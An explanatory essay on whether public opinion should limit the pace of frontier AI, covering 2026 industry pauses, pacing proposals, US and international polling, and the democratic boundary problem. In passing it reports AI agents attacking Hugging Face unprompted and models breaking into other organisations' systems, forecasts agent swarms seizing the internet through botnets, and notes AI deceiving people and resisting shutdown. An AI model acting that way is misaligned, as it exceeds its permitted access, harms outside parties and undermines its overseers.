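# Should public preferences limit the pace of frontier AI, and who has standing to decide?

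## The question and who sets the pace now

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that work on the most capable AI systems should slow down. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, was the first. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Within days critics asked who should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubted that the industry should police itself at all. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposed a citizens' assembly (a body of people drawn by lot) independent of both the companies and national governments.

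A few companies, their investors and two or three governments now set the pace of frontier AI. In surveys, most Americans say AI is moving too fast. Should public preferences limit how fast developers move? If so, whose preferences count, and who may speak for everyone the technology affects?

### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Developers first pretrain it by feeding a very large body of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights. The training program gradually changes the weights until the model predicts the data well. Pretraining uses a great many specialised chips, often for months, and is the slowest and most expensive stage, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Developers then train the model further, rewarding it for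 solving problems and behaving as they want. They test it, use it inside the company and usually release it.

Much of this labour is computer work, such as writing code, setting up small experiments and reading the results, and AI systems now do part of it. Suppose a company trains a model that writes good training code. Its researchers use it to build the next model sooner. That model does the same work better, so the one after it takes even less time to build. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when each generation of AI speeds up the development of the next.

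It is less clear how far the process has gone. Amodei writes that it is starting to happen across the industry. *When AI builds itself*, published by his company, Anthropic, puts full recursive self-improvement in the future and calls it "not inevitable". The two statements are consistent if the early stage means AI helping human researchers and the full version means AI building its successors with little or no human help. As evidence of the early stage, Anthropic reports that its engineers now ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The quantity of code is a poor measure of research progress, since the extra code may not mean more experiments. An outside estimate is lower. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models'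 ability at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of that to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report.

### Which decisions set the pace, and who takes them

Pace here means how quickly companies train and release more capable models. Each company affects it by deciding how many chips to buy or rent, how many researchers to hire, how to divide them between capability and safety work, and when to start pretraining. Once the model exists, the company decides how soon its own staff may use it to build the next one and when customers get it.

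Outsiders see a model's release but little of the work that precedes it. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk, replying to Amodei, said research itself was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A company that did this would look slower from outside but could still use the withheld model to speed up its research.

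Executives make nearly all of these decisions, under boards of directors that approve large budgets and can replace the chief executive. Investors rarely choose a training date, but they influence these decisions first by funding chips and staff, and later by voting on directors and threatening to sell. xAI raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and AI development, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November 2026, the largest on record. Eleven days later Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model, and its shares closed 15.9% higher. This is weak evidence that shareholders welcomed the delay, because it is only one day's price and there was a lot of other AI news that day.

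Governments influence the pace of frontier AI in a few ways. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, which limits the computing power of Chinese developers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not limit how fast they develop AI. The most direct intervention came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes both episodes and says that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. The government therefore has some power to stop a release, at least temporarily, but it has relied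 on bargaining and a law that Congress wrote for another purpose.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies also slowed themselves down. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. The same report says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed in July and August that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

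Anthropic's delay came at an earlier stage of development. The company moved the pretraining of its next Claude from November to January, a wait of at least six weeks. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, the fit between a model's behaviour and what people intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay, which he called very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and was moving more than 100 others. UA.News notes that smaller-scale research continued in the meantime, which will make up some of the lost time.

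*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also now wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve future ones. The company that ordered each of these pauses decides when to end it. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay of its next model if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

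### Amodei's three steps

The September essay gives two reasons for slowing down. One is the acceleration that comes from AI building AI. The other is an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei worries about a more capable swarm with the same tendencies. He estimates that within six to twelve months, such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's forecast, and the essay gives no calculation to support it.

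He also explains why he thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when others called for one. Developers then could not have used the time well, because the models were too weak to show the failures that safety researchers needed to study. Today's models do show them. An extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, spent on alignment, could in his view greatly reduce the risk. Pacing, as he defines it, leaves training and technical progress running and makes sure that companies take adequate time to make their models safe, with outsiders to confirm it. He proposes three steps:

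1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives a team from outside, such as METR, continuing access of the kind its employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, and Altman said that OpenAI would follow.
2. *Democratic coordination.* Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They need government support for part of this, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
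3. *Global coordination.* The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that the other side complies.

A company can take the first step alone, while the third is up to states. Amodei's essay treats the public mainly as a beneficiary of the extra time. He writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used," and slower progress leaves more room for public deliberation. He does not specify in that passage what form that say should take or whether it extends to the pace.

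OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested an agreed limit on how much frontier capability may grow in a year, and called for "strong public oversight" of the most powerful systems.

### What changed between October and December

Control of the pace itself changed very little. The companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September. Eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report. Meanwhile, lawyers were advising the companies on how to agree on safety without breaking competition law, as in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 3 November 2026).

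Embedded evaluators have started work at Anthropic. They can observe and report, but the role Amodei describes does not let them stop a training run. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised. Anthropic also gained public shareholders when it listed on the stock market. The midterm elections may eventually matter more. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* reports that Democrats take control of Congress in 2027 and many want binding rules, though President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. Trump said in November that he had agreed to "joint guardrails" with China but did not specify them, according to KSL's *As US pushes to 'win' AI race*.

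The companies' requests became more specific. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. Under the speed limit, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. The government could also block the training or release of a model. Such a law would shift some control over the pace from executives to officials, but in early December 2026 it was still a proposal.

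### Whether, how fast, and on what conditions

People who argue about slowing AI are often answering different questions. One is whether anyone should build a certain kind of system at all. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* contrasts their position with that of Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. Amodei calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states might build the technology first, its benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

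How fast to build superintelligence is a separate question from whether to build it. Someone can want it built and still want it to take twenty years. The yearly cap that OpenAI suggested in 2023 and the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days both concern only speed. According to the economics newsletter Noahpinion, the biggest question in the pacing debate is the use of AI to design better AI.

Conditions on AI development, such as who audits a model, who pays for damage and what safeguards a company must have, can also change the pace without mentioning it. Amodei would block models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match, so the pace would depend on how quickly the safety work succeeds. If it never succeeded, the condition would amount to a ban. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement that Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman published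 on 30 November, also falls between setting conditions and setting the pace, because it calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Keeping these questions separate is useful because an argument for giving the public a say over one may fail for another. For example, a town might reasonably claim a vote on whether to build a dam and leave the thickness of the concrete to engineers.

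### Standing, legitimacy and the strength of a constraint

A person has standing in a decision if others are obliged to let them take part or to answer their objection. Courts use the word more narrowly, to mean the right to bring a case. Having an opinion about a decision does not give someone standing in it. For example, a stranger may think a couple should not marry, and may even be right, but the couple do not owe the stranger a reply.

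Legitimacy is the property of a decision or institution that gives people reason to accept a decision even when they disagree with it. Voters on the losing side, for example, have reason to obey the winning side's tax law. A legitimate decision can still be a bad one. And if a chief executive happened to choose the best possible pace for AI, people could still ask what entitled that person to choose it for them. Isabelle Freiling, who studies the societal implications of AI at the University of Utah, told KSL that broad public debate would give AI regulation legitimacy. She compared leaving the matter to technology companies to letting Exxon decide how to regulate oil.

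Saying that the public has standing doesn't settle how much influence its wishes can have. In one hypothetical case, a government agency must approve each large training run.

- *Input:* the agency holds a hearing, listens to objectors and then decides as it thinks best.
- *Weight:* the agency must count public opposition as a reason against the run, and may approve it only if it can point to stronger reasons in favour.
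- *Veto:* a citizens' assembly votes on the run, and if it votes no, the run does not start.

People can use input and weight to push for faster or slower work, so patients waiting for a cure could ask for faster work. A veto can only block work, and one held by a majority is very different from one held by each person.

The public may bring preferences, interests, rights or consent to such a hearing. If a company plans a chemical plant at the edge of a town, a neighbour who does not want it there has a preference. She also has an interest in clean air, because a leak would damage her lungs whether or not she had ever heard of the plant. Her baby has the same interest but no preference about the plant. If the law forbids the company to let harmful fumes drift onto her land, she has a right that the company must respect even if the rest of the town would profit from the fumes. Consent is an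 act. She gives it if she understands the danger, is free to refuse, and signs an agreement to accept it, perhaps in return for payment.

What people want often differs from what they have consented to. If a company plans to build a plant that may harm its neighbours' health, one neighbour might want it built because he hopes for a job there, without having agreed to breathe the fumes. Another might sign the company's agreement because she needs the money, while still wishing it had chosen another town. A poll of the street would measure how many people want the plant, but not how many had consented to it or whether the company was about to violate anyone's rights.

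## What the public wants, and what a survey answer is worth

In repeated polls, most Americans have said that AI is moving too fast. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports one of the more careful polls, which the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research ran from 24 to 28 September 2026, about two weeks after Amodei's first essay. Of 2,140 adults, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% thought too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was about right. The Associated Press story on the same poll, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, gives the last figure as 27%.

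AP-NORC uses a probability panel, which means researchers pick households at random and invite them to join. Many cheaper polls use opt-in panels, whose members volunteered to take surveys online. Pollsters can weight an opt-in sample to match the population in age and education, but they can't be sure that volunteers think like everyone else.

Other pollsters got similar results earlier in the year. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), respondents could also say they were not sure, and 16% did. YouGov asked about the pace twice in a month, with slightly different wording.

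| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | not given | 2% |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The share saying "too fast" barely changed between the first and last of these polls, although in that time OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and several chief executives called for a slowdown. Majorities in both parties hold this view, though it is more common among Democrats (76% in the AP-NORC poll) than Republicans (54%). The pattern by age is less clear, since people under 30 were more worried about the speed than people over 60 in the AP-NORC poll, but adults under 45 were more likely than older adults to think the pace about right in YouGov's later poll.

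It is hard to know exactly what these people think is moving too fast. When Fox News asked registered voters about the use of AI instead of its development, the split was nearly the same, with about 6 in 10 saying too quickly, 3 in 10 the right pace and 6% too slowly. Many respondents may be giving one answer to two different questions, how fast companies should train new models and how fast chatbots should arrive at the office.

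Their reasons differ too. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Far fewer people expect a catastrophe. When YouGov asked whether everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. In the same poll, 65% said AI was advancing too quickly, so about two-thirds or more of that group did not agree with that prediction. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post that asked a softer question, and 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from AI.

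This matters for anyone who wants to act on the majority's wishes. The Associated Press spoke to Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who pictures self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. A six-week delay to make a model's weights harder to steal would not help him.

### Slow down, pause, ban or regulate

Asked what should be done about AI, Americans mostly want it to continue under tighter control. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, respondents preferred to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. They did not expect AI companies to manage it responsibly on their own, and more of them wanted the government to restrict AI development than to promote it.

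The size of the majority for a particular remedy depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives the clearest evidence. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels on 10 and 11 June, and made them choose between two policies at a time. One policy was mandatory safety standards for the most advanced models, including guardrails against bioweapons and against AI escaping human control. Another was no regulation, with users bearing all responsibility for illegal activity. A third was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe.

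- Standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%.
- Standards beat the ban by 66% to 21%.
- The ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%.

Campaigners for a ban could accurately quote the 63%, and those against it the 21%. Together, the two numbers suggest that most voters would take a temporary ban if the only alternative were no rules, but would much rather have rules.

The same survey found some even larger majorities. For example, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. These results deserve less trust than the forced choices because people tend to agree with statements an interviewer puts to them, and neither statement mentions a drawback. The 82% also supported a condition for building superintelligence, which could delay it by two years or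 fifty.

A pause on advanced AI can get majority support when people are able to support several policies at once. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove advanced AI safe. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. The two shares add up to well over 100%, so at least a third of respondents supported both, even though a company can't pause development and continue it slowly at the same time. Presumably many of them wanted caution in general and ticked every option that sounded cautious.

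Asked about superhuman AI, 64% of adults said either that nobody should ever build it (30%) or that developers should build it only after confirming that they can control it and make it safe. Only 16% wanted companies to carry on as normal or go as fast as possible. The share who wanted the same for expert-level AI, which performs as well as skilled human experts, is uncertain because Bryson Gillette gives it as just under 1 in 10 in the summary and 17% in a later breakdown.

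Two of these sponsors have a side in the debate. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause. The AI Policy Institute calls its research independent but also argues for safety rules. Sponsors choose the questions, and a sponsor who wants a pause is more likely to ask about one. Still, AP-NORC, Pew and YouGov, which do not campaign on AI, also find that a majority is worried about the pace, so the two sponsors can't have invented that result. Their choice of questions matters most when measuring exactly how many people support a pause or a ban.

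### Slower, but still ahead of China

Most respondents in the CBS News survey also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Support for that goal was weaker in other polls. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 43% called it extremely or very important that the United States lead the world in AI, 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% called it not too important or not important at all. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults placed high importance on keeping AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half placed high importance on competing with China.

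Wanting to slow AI down is compatible with wanting to stay ahead of China. Someone who wants both may think the United States can hold China back, for example through export controls on AI, which 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported in the AI Policy Institute's survey. They may hope for an agreement that slows both countries. Or they may believe the American lead is large enough to give some of it up, although few Americans do. In Pew's survey, 12% thought the United States was ahead, 36% thought China was, and 33% weren't sure.

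A poll with a separate question about each wish can't show which one people would give up if they couldn't have them all. Two pollsters asked voters to choose. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll of registered voters in which 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach that manages the risks and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters in March which was the bigger risk. Forty-three per cent said letting companies develop AI with limited regulation, 33% said strict regulation that might allow a country like China to take the lead, and 23% weren't sure.

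Support for the cautious option fell from about 80% in the Fox question to 43% in the Napolitan question. Some of the fall comes from people who were unsure, and the Fox question was about speed while the Napolitan question was about regulation. But the wording probably also had an effect. The Fox question presented rapid development as helping with China and stated no drawback to the careful option, whereas the Napolitan question gave losing the lead to China as the drawback of caution. Even with that drawback stated, the cautious option still came out ahead, though without a majority.

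Some pollsters have asked about a different trade-off. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to take their time over AI and avoid mistakes at the first attempt, even if that delayed breakthroughs, and 23% wanted them to move quickly even if that led to mistakes. Both options have a drawback, but the slow one assumes that going slowly prevents mistakes, and people disagree about whether it does. A harder question would offer a slower pace that might make AI safer but would certainly delay some medicines.

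### Outside the United States

Most detailed polling on the pace of AI is American. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and urges people to work on AI risk, says large majorities in Europe and Australia also think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but it cites no survey alongside the claim.

The evidence on regulation is better. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two imaginary proposals with randomly chosen features. Randomizing the features lets researchers work out how much each one sways the choice.

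Respondents read a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, then chose between proposals presented in pairs. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or innovation in AI. Either governments or technology companies wrote the rules, which applied either nationally or internationally.

Purpose mattered most. A proposal to strengthen safety was 12 percentage points more likely to win than one to strengthen innovation, about four times the effect of either other feature. Both proposals in a pair had the same purpose about 43% of the time, so purpose could affect the choice only in the remaining pairs, where people must have chosen safety roughly 60% of the time. This is a clear preference but much narrower than the 78% or 80% in some American polls, probably because respondents had to give up something else they might value.

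The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. In China the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. Even so, support for regulating AI in general was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States. Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones, while Americans had no clear preference. Brazilian respondents slightly preferred that technology companies write the rules.

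These results don't measure how fast people want AI to develop, because the study didn't ask about pace or tell respondents how much innovation they would give up by choosing safety. An online survey company supplied the samples and matched them to each country's population by age, gender and education. That matching can't fully make up for missing people who are rarely or never online, and there are far more of them in India than in Germany. The study also left out much of Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. A developer who cites current polls as the views of "the public" is mostly citing the views of Americans.

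### Does the answer exist before the question?

Suppose a pollster asks someone whether AI is advancing too quickly. She has never thought about it, but she remembers a news story about lost jobs and says "too quickly". If the pollster had asked the next day, after a chatbot had helped her son with his homework, she might have said "about right". Political scientists call an answer made up on the spot like this a non-attitude. Philip Converse raised the problem in 1964, after comparing what the same Americans told interviewers over several years. Many of their answers on policy questions changed almost at random.

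Survey questions about AI are likely to draw non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no real opinion on the subject. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% of adults said they knew just some things or hardly anything about AI. But there are signs that the main answers on pace are not just random.

Pew's survey let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did. In the AP-NORC poll, nearly everyone picked one of the three speeds. If many people were guessing "too fast", that share should be lower in Pew's survey, but it was almost identical, at 63% in Pew's survey and 64% in the AP-NORC poll. The shares for "about right" and "too slow" did differ. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two pollsters used different panels in different months.

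The answers to the AI Policy Institute's forced choices are also consistent with one another. Voters as a group preferred standards to a ban, a ban to no regulation, and standards to no regulation, the last by the widest margin. Random answers would have produced three near-ties.

The best test of a survey answer is to ask the same people again. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two waves of an online panel, one in February and March and the other in June and July. Both waves asked the core questions, and the tables show the totals for each. Steady totals would be reassuring but not conclusive, because they would stay the same if one person in ten moved from "too fast" to "about right" and as many moved the other way.

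### Wording, importance and second thoughts

A framing effect occurs when people answer differently because a pollster words the same options differently. For example, a pollster could describe a six-month delay to a model as a six-month wait for whatever the model would have discovered. Someone who supports the delay but opposes the wait hasn't settled what they think about the policy.

Support for a policy can also depend on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about a ban on local data centres, the buildings that house the computers for AI. The wording of the ban stayed the same, but 57% chose it when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, and 38% chose it when the alternative was data centres with guardrails. A voter can sensibly prefer a ban to an unregulated data centre, but prefer a regulated data centre to a ban. Reporting that "57% want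 to ban data centres" is therefore incomplete without mentioning the alternative.

Multiple-choice questions can also hide mixed feelings. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* argues that they flatten contradictions into a single data point, and it lets people speak at length instead. The polling firm behind it sells this kind of research and so has an interest in the claim, but the point is right. Kelly Opp of Albuquerque, one of the Associated Press's interviewees, thought AI was wonderful for some purposes, worried that it would make people lazy and cost them personal connections, and said that the speed didn't really bother her. A multiple-choice question about pace would record her answer as "about right" or possibly "too slow" and leave out her worries.

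People may hold a firm opinion on an issue that has low salience for them, meaning they consider it less important than other issues. Most Americans could want AI slowed down and still choose their representatives on prices or immigration, so a politician who ignored them on AI would lose few votes. 80,000 Hours, which would like people to give AI risk more weight, concedes that it "isn't yet extremely important" to the people who agree with it. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, but that is a prediction about other people and doesn't show how the respondents themselves would vote.

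80,000 Hours also calls public opinion on AI "very flexible" and says it is shifting rapidly, but answers to the pace question were stable, with about the same share saying "too fast" in September as in February. General attitudes have moved more. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, and among adults under 30 the figure rose from 36% to 47%. If that continues, people may hold the same view on pace but care about it more.

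A raw preference is the answer someone gives at the dinner table, while a considered preference is the one she would hold after hearing the facts and the arguments on each side and having time to reflect. The difference matters because a law could bind developers for years, and it would be odd to base it on a preference people would abandon after an afternoon's discussion.

The Future of Life Institute's survey did a little to help respondents form considered preferences. They read descriptions of expert-level and superhuman AI and rated reasons for and against building each. They took the benefits seriously, with 83% calling curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, but most still wanted strict conditions or a ban. However, the sponsor wrote the descriptions, and reading a page on a screen involves much less deliberation than arguing with someone who disagrees.

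In the survey, 79% of people who scored high on a quiz about current AI said possible human extinction was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored low. But the quiz asked whether AI can already deceive people and resist being shut down, and the correct answer was yes, so people who already feared AI would have found those questions easier. This weakens the evidence that better-informed people are more cautious. People who *rated themselves* as advanced or expert were also unusually open to unrestricted development, with 46% in favour. Citizens' assemblies are better suited to testing whether learning more about AI changes what people want, because participants have days to consider it rather than minutes.

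### Do people show what they really want by using AI?

Some people distrust polls altogether and would rather look at what the public does. Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which are inferred from people's choices. Telling a pollster that AI should slow down takes little effort. Using AI takes time and sometimes money, so people's choice to use it might be better evidence of what they want.

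And people do use it. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of American adults who used AI every day in their personal lives rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% in November, while the share who never used it fell from 51% to 38%. One could argue from this as follows:

1. People choose freely to use AI.
2. People who freely choose a product value it.
3. People who value a product approve of the pace at which companies develop it.
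4. So the growing number of users approve of the pace, whatever they tell pollsters.

The first premise is only partly true. Daily use at work also rose, from 15% to 23%, and some of those workers use AI because a manager told them to. But many people choose to use it at home, so this doesn't defeat the argument.

People who stop using AI still can't avoid most of the effects of its development. Suppose a graphic designer fears that AI will soon take her clients. If she gives up her chatbot, she will work more slowly than her competitors and be just as likely to lose her clients to AI. It makes sense for her to keep using the chatbot even if she would vote for a slower pace of development.

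A little arithmetic shows how weak the inference is. Suppose the chatbot is worth *b* to her each month, and the pace of development harms her by *h* each month. Suppose also that *N* users support that pace equally as customers. If she quits, she loses *b* and spares herself about *h*/*N*, so she will keep using the chatbot as long as *h* is less than *N* × *b*. If the chatbot is worth $20 a month to her and there are 100 million users, her use of it shows only that the pace harms her by less than $2 billion a month, which is true of everybody.

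A large employer that cancelled thousands of subscriptions, or an organised boycott, would have more influence than a single user. But the ordinary user decides alone, and she is choosing only whether to have the product, because the pace of AI development will be the same either way.

The polls also fit this explanation better than they fit hidden approval. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who used AI to research topics that interested them rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, while the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. In the ABC News and Washington Post poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 50% said it was good for them personally, so at least 7% said both. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she regularly uses AI to create assignments and is frustrated that the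 president opposes regulating it.

People who choose to use AI every day probably get real benefits from it, and they would lose those benefits if a policy took the products away. Their use is a good reason to doubt that the public wants AI shut down, which agrees with what people told CBS News. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the public wants a slower pace, because a company that delays its next model can leave the current one running. Users would then lose only the improvements, and only for a while. It is hard to tell from their use of current products how much they would mind that.

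### A direction, not a speed

If 64% of Americans say AI is developing "too fast", and they mean it, then the median American wants it to develop more slowly. In the four 2026 polls on pace, between 1% and 8% wanted it to develop faster, so a developer who plans to speed up can't claim that the American public is asking for it.

The AP-NORC result doesn't show how much slower the 64% want development to go. All of them could want a small slowdown, or all of them could want development to stop. The other surveys narrow this down a little. About a fifth of likely voters preferred a temporary ban even to mandatory standards, and 30% of adults in the Future of Life Institute's survey wanted nobody ever to build superhuman AI. So a sizeable minority wants strict limits, while most people are somewhere between that and the present pace.

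The proposals before Congress and the companies need numbers, such as the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's speed limit or the size of OpenAI's yearly cap. None of these polls included such a figure, and few respondents would probably have had an opinion on one. Pollsters could learn more by describing a delay of a specific length, along with what it might prevent and its likely downsides, and randomly varying the length between respondents. Until someone does that, a legislator can fairly cite the polls as support for a waiting period, but not for choosing 90 days over 60.

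## Who counts as the public

Most polls on the pace of AI have surveyed American adults, who are roughly one in thirty of the world's people, but a model trained in California can affect everyone else too. Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, argues that AI makes every citizen a stakeholder, because people use it and live with its effects on healthcare, insurance and the media. Someone has to decide who the public is before anyone can act on what the public wants, and a vote can't settle this because someone would first have to decide who can vote.

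### The vote before the vote

Suppose California holds a referendum on how fast its companies may train frontier models, and people in Nevada object that they should vote too. California could first hold a referendum on whether to include them, but then someone would have to decide whether Nevadans may vote in that one, and so on without end. The political theorist Frederick Whelan called this the boundary problem in 1983. *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (Abizadeh, 2008) quotes his conclusion that it is "one matter of collective decision that cannot be decided democratically." In 1970, the democratic theorist Robert Dahl had complained that the great political philosophers almost totally neglected the question of who makes up the people.

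The problem is also practical. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, gives the example of Northern Ireland, where an old-style Unionist and an Irish nationalist can both be sincere democrats. The Unionist would accept a referendum of the whole United Kingdom on Northern Ireland's future, but the nationalist would reject the result because he thinks the border that defines the United Kingdom is arbitrary.

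Some philosophers think the problem has no solution. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, describes two conclusions they draw. The conservative one is to keep the states we have, since any new borders would be just as arbitrary. The radical one is to let people outside a boundary challenge it at any time. Miller accepts neither, pointing out that new borders have sometimes helped democracy and that a people whose membership is always in dispute can't make coherent decisions over time.

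Arrhenius is more hopeful. He distinguishes an ideal, which is a goal we use to judge institutions, from a decision method, which is a practical way of pursuing the goal. Voting is a method, so it can't choose its own voters, but we might be able to use the ideal behind it to decide who should vote. If we value democracy because people should share influence fairly, we can ask which electorate would share it most fairly, even if nobody can create that electorate exactly.

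Existing national borders are a poor ideal for deciding who counts as the public. Arrhenius imagines that the United States must test a nuclear weapon either in Nevada, where the fallout would kill Americans, or near the Mexican border, where the wind would carry all of it into Mexico. American voters choose the border. If citizenship decides who counts, their choice is perfectly democratic, even though the Mexicans it harms had no vote.

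### Everyone affected

The obvious fault in the nuclear vote is that the people who would suffer had no part in it. The all-affected principle is meant to correct this fault. Dahl wrote in 1970 that everyone affected by a government's decisions "should have the right to participate in that government." Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, state more generally that people should have a say in a decision if, and only if, it affects their interests. The political theorist Archon Fung extends the principle to organisations other than states if their actions regularly or deeply affect people, which matters for AI because companies make most of the decisions about pace. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces the principle's appeal to the basic intuition that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect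 their lives.

Who counts as the public depends on what it means for a decision to "affect" someone. It could mean that the decision actually, probably or possibly affects them. Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that only "possibly affects" makes sense.

Suppose a company is choosing between training a new model now and waiting a year. A translator in Nairobi will lose her clients if the company trains now and keep them if it waits. Under the actual version, the company must include the people its choice will actually affect. But it can't list them until it knows what it will choose, and that choice may depend on whom it includes. Using probabilities doesn't help, because the probability of each outcome also depends on who takes part.

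Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any available option might affect. But a group with the power to decide one question can usually take up others, so almost anyone might be affected by something it could decide. Goodin concludes that virtually everyone everywhere should have a vote on virtually everything. He knows this is impossible and looks to international law as a substitute.

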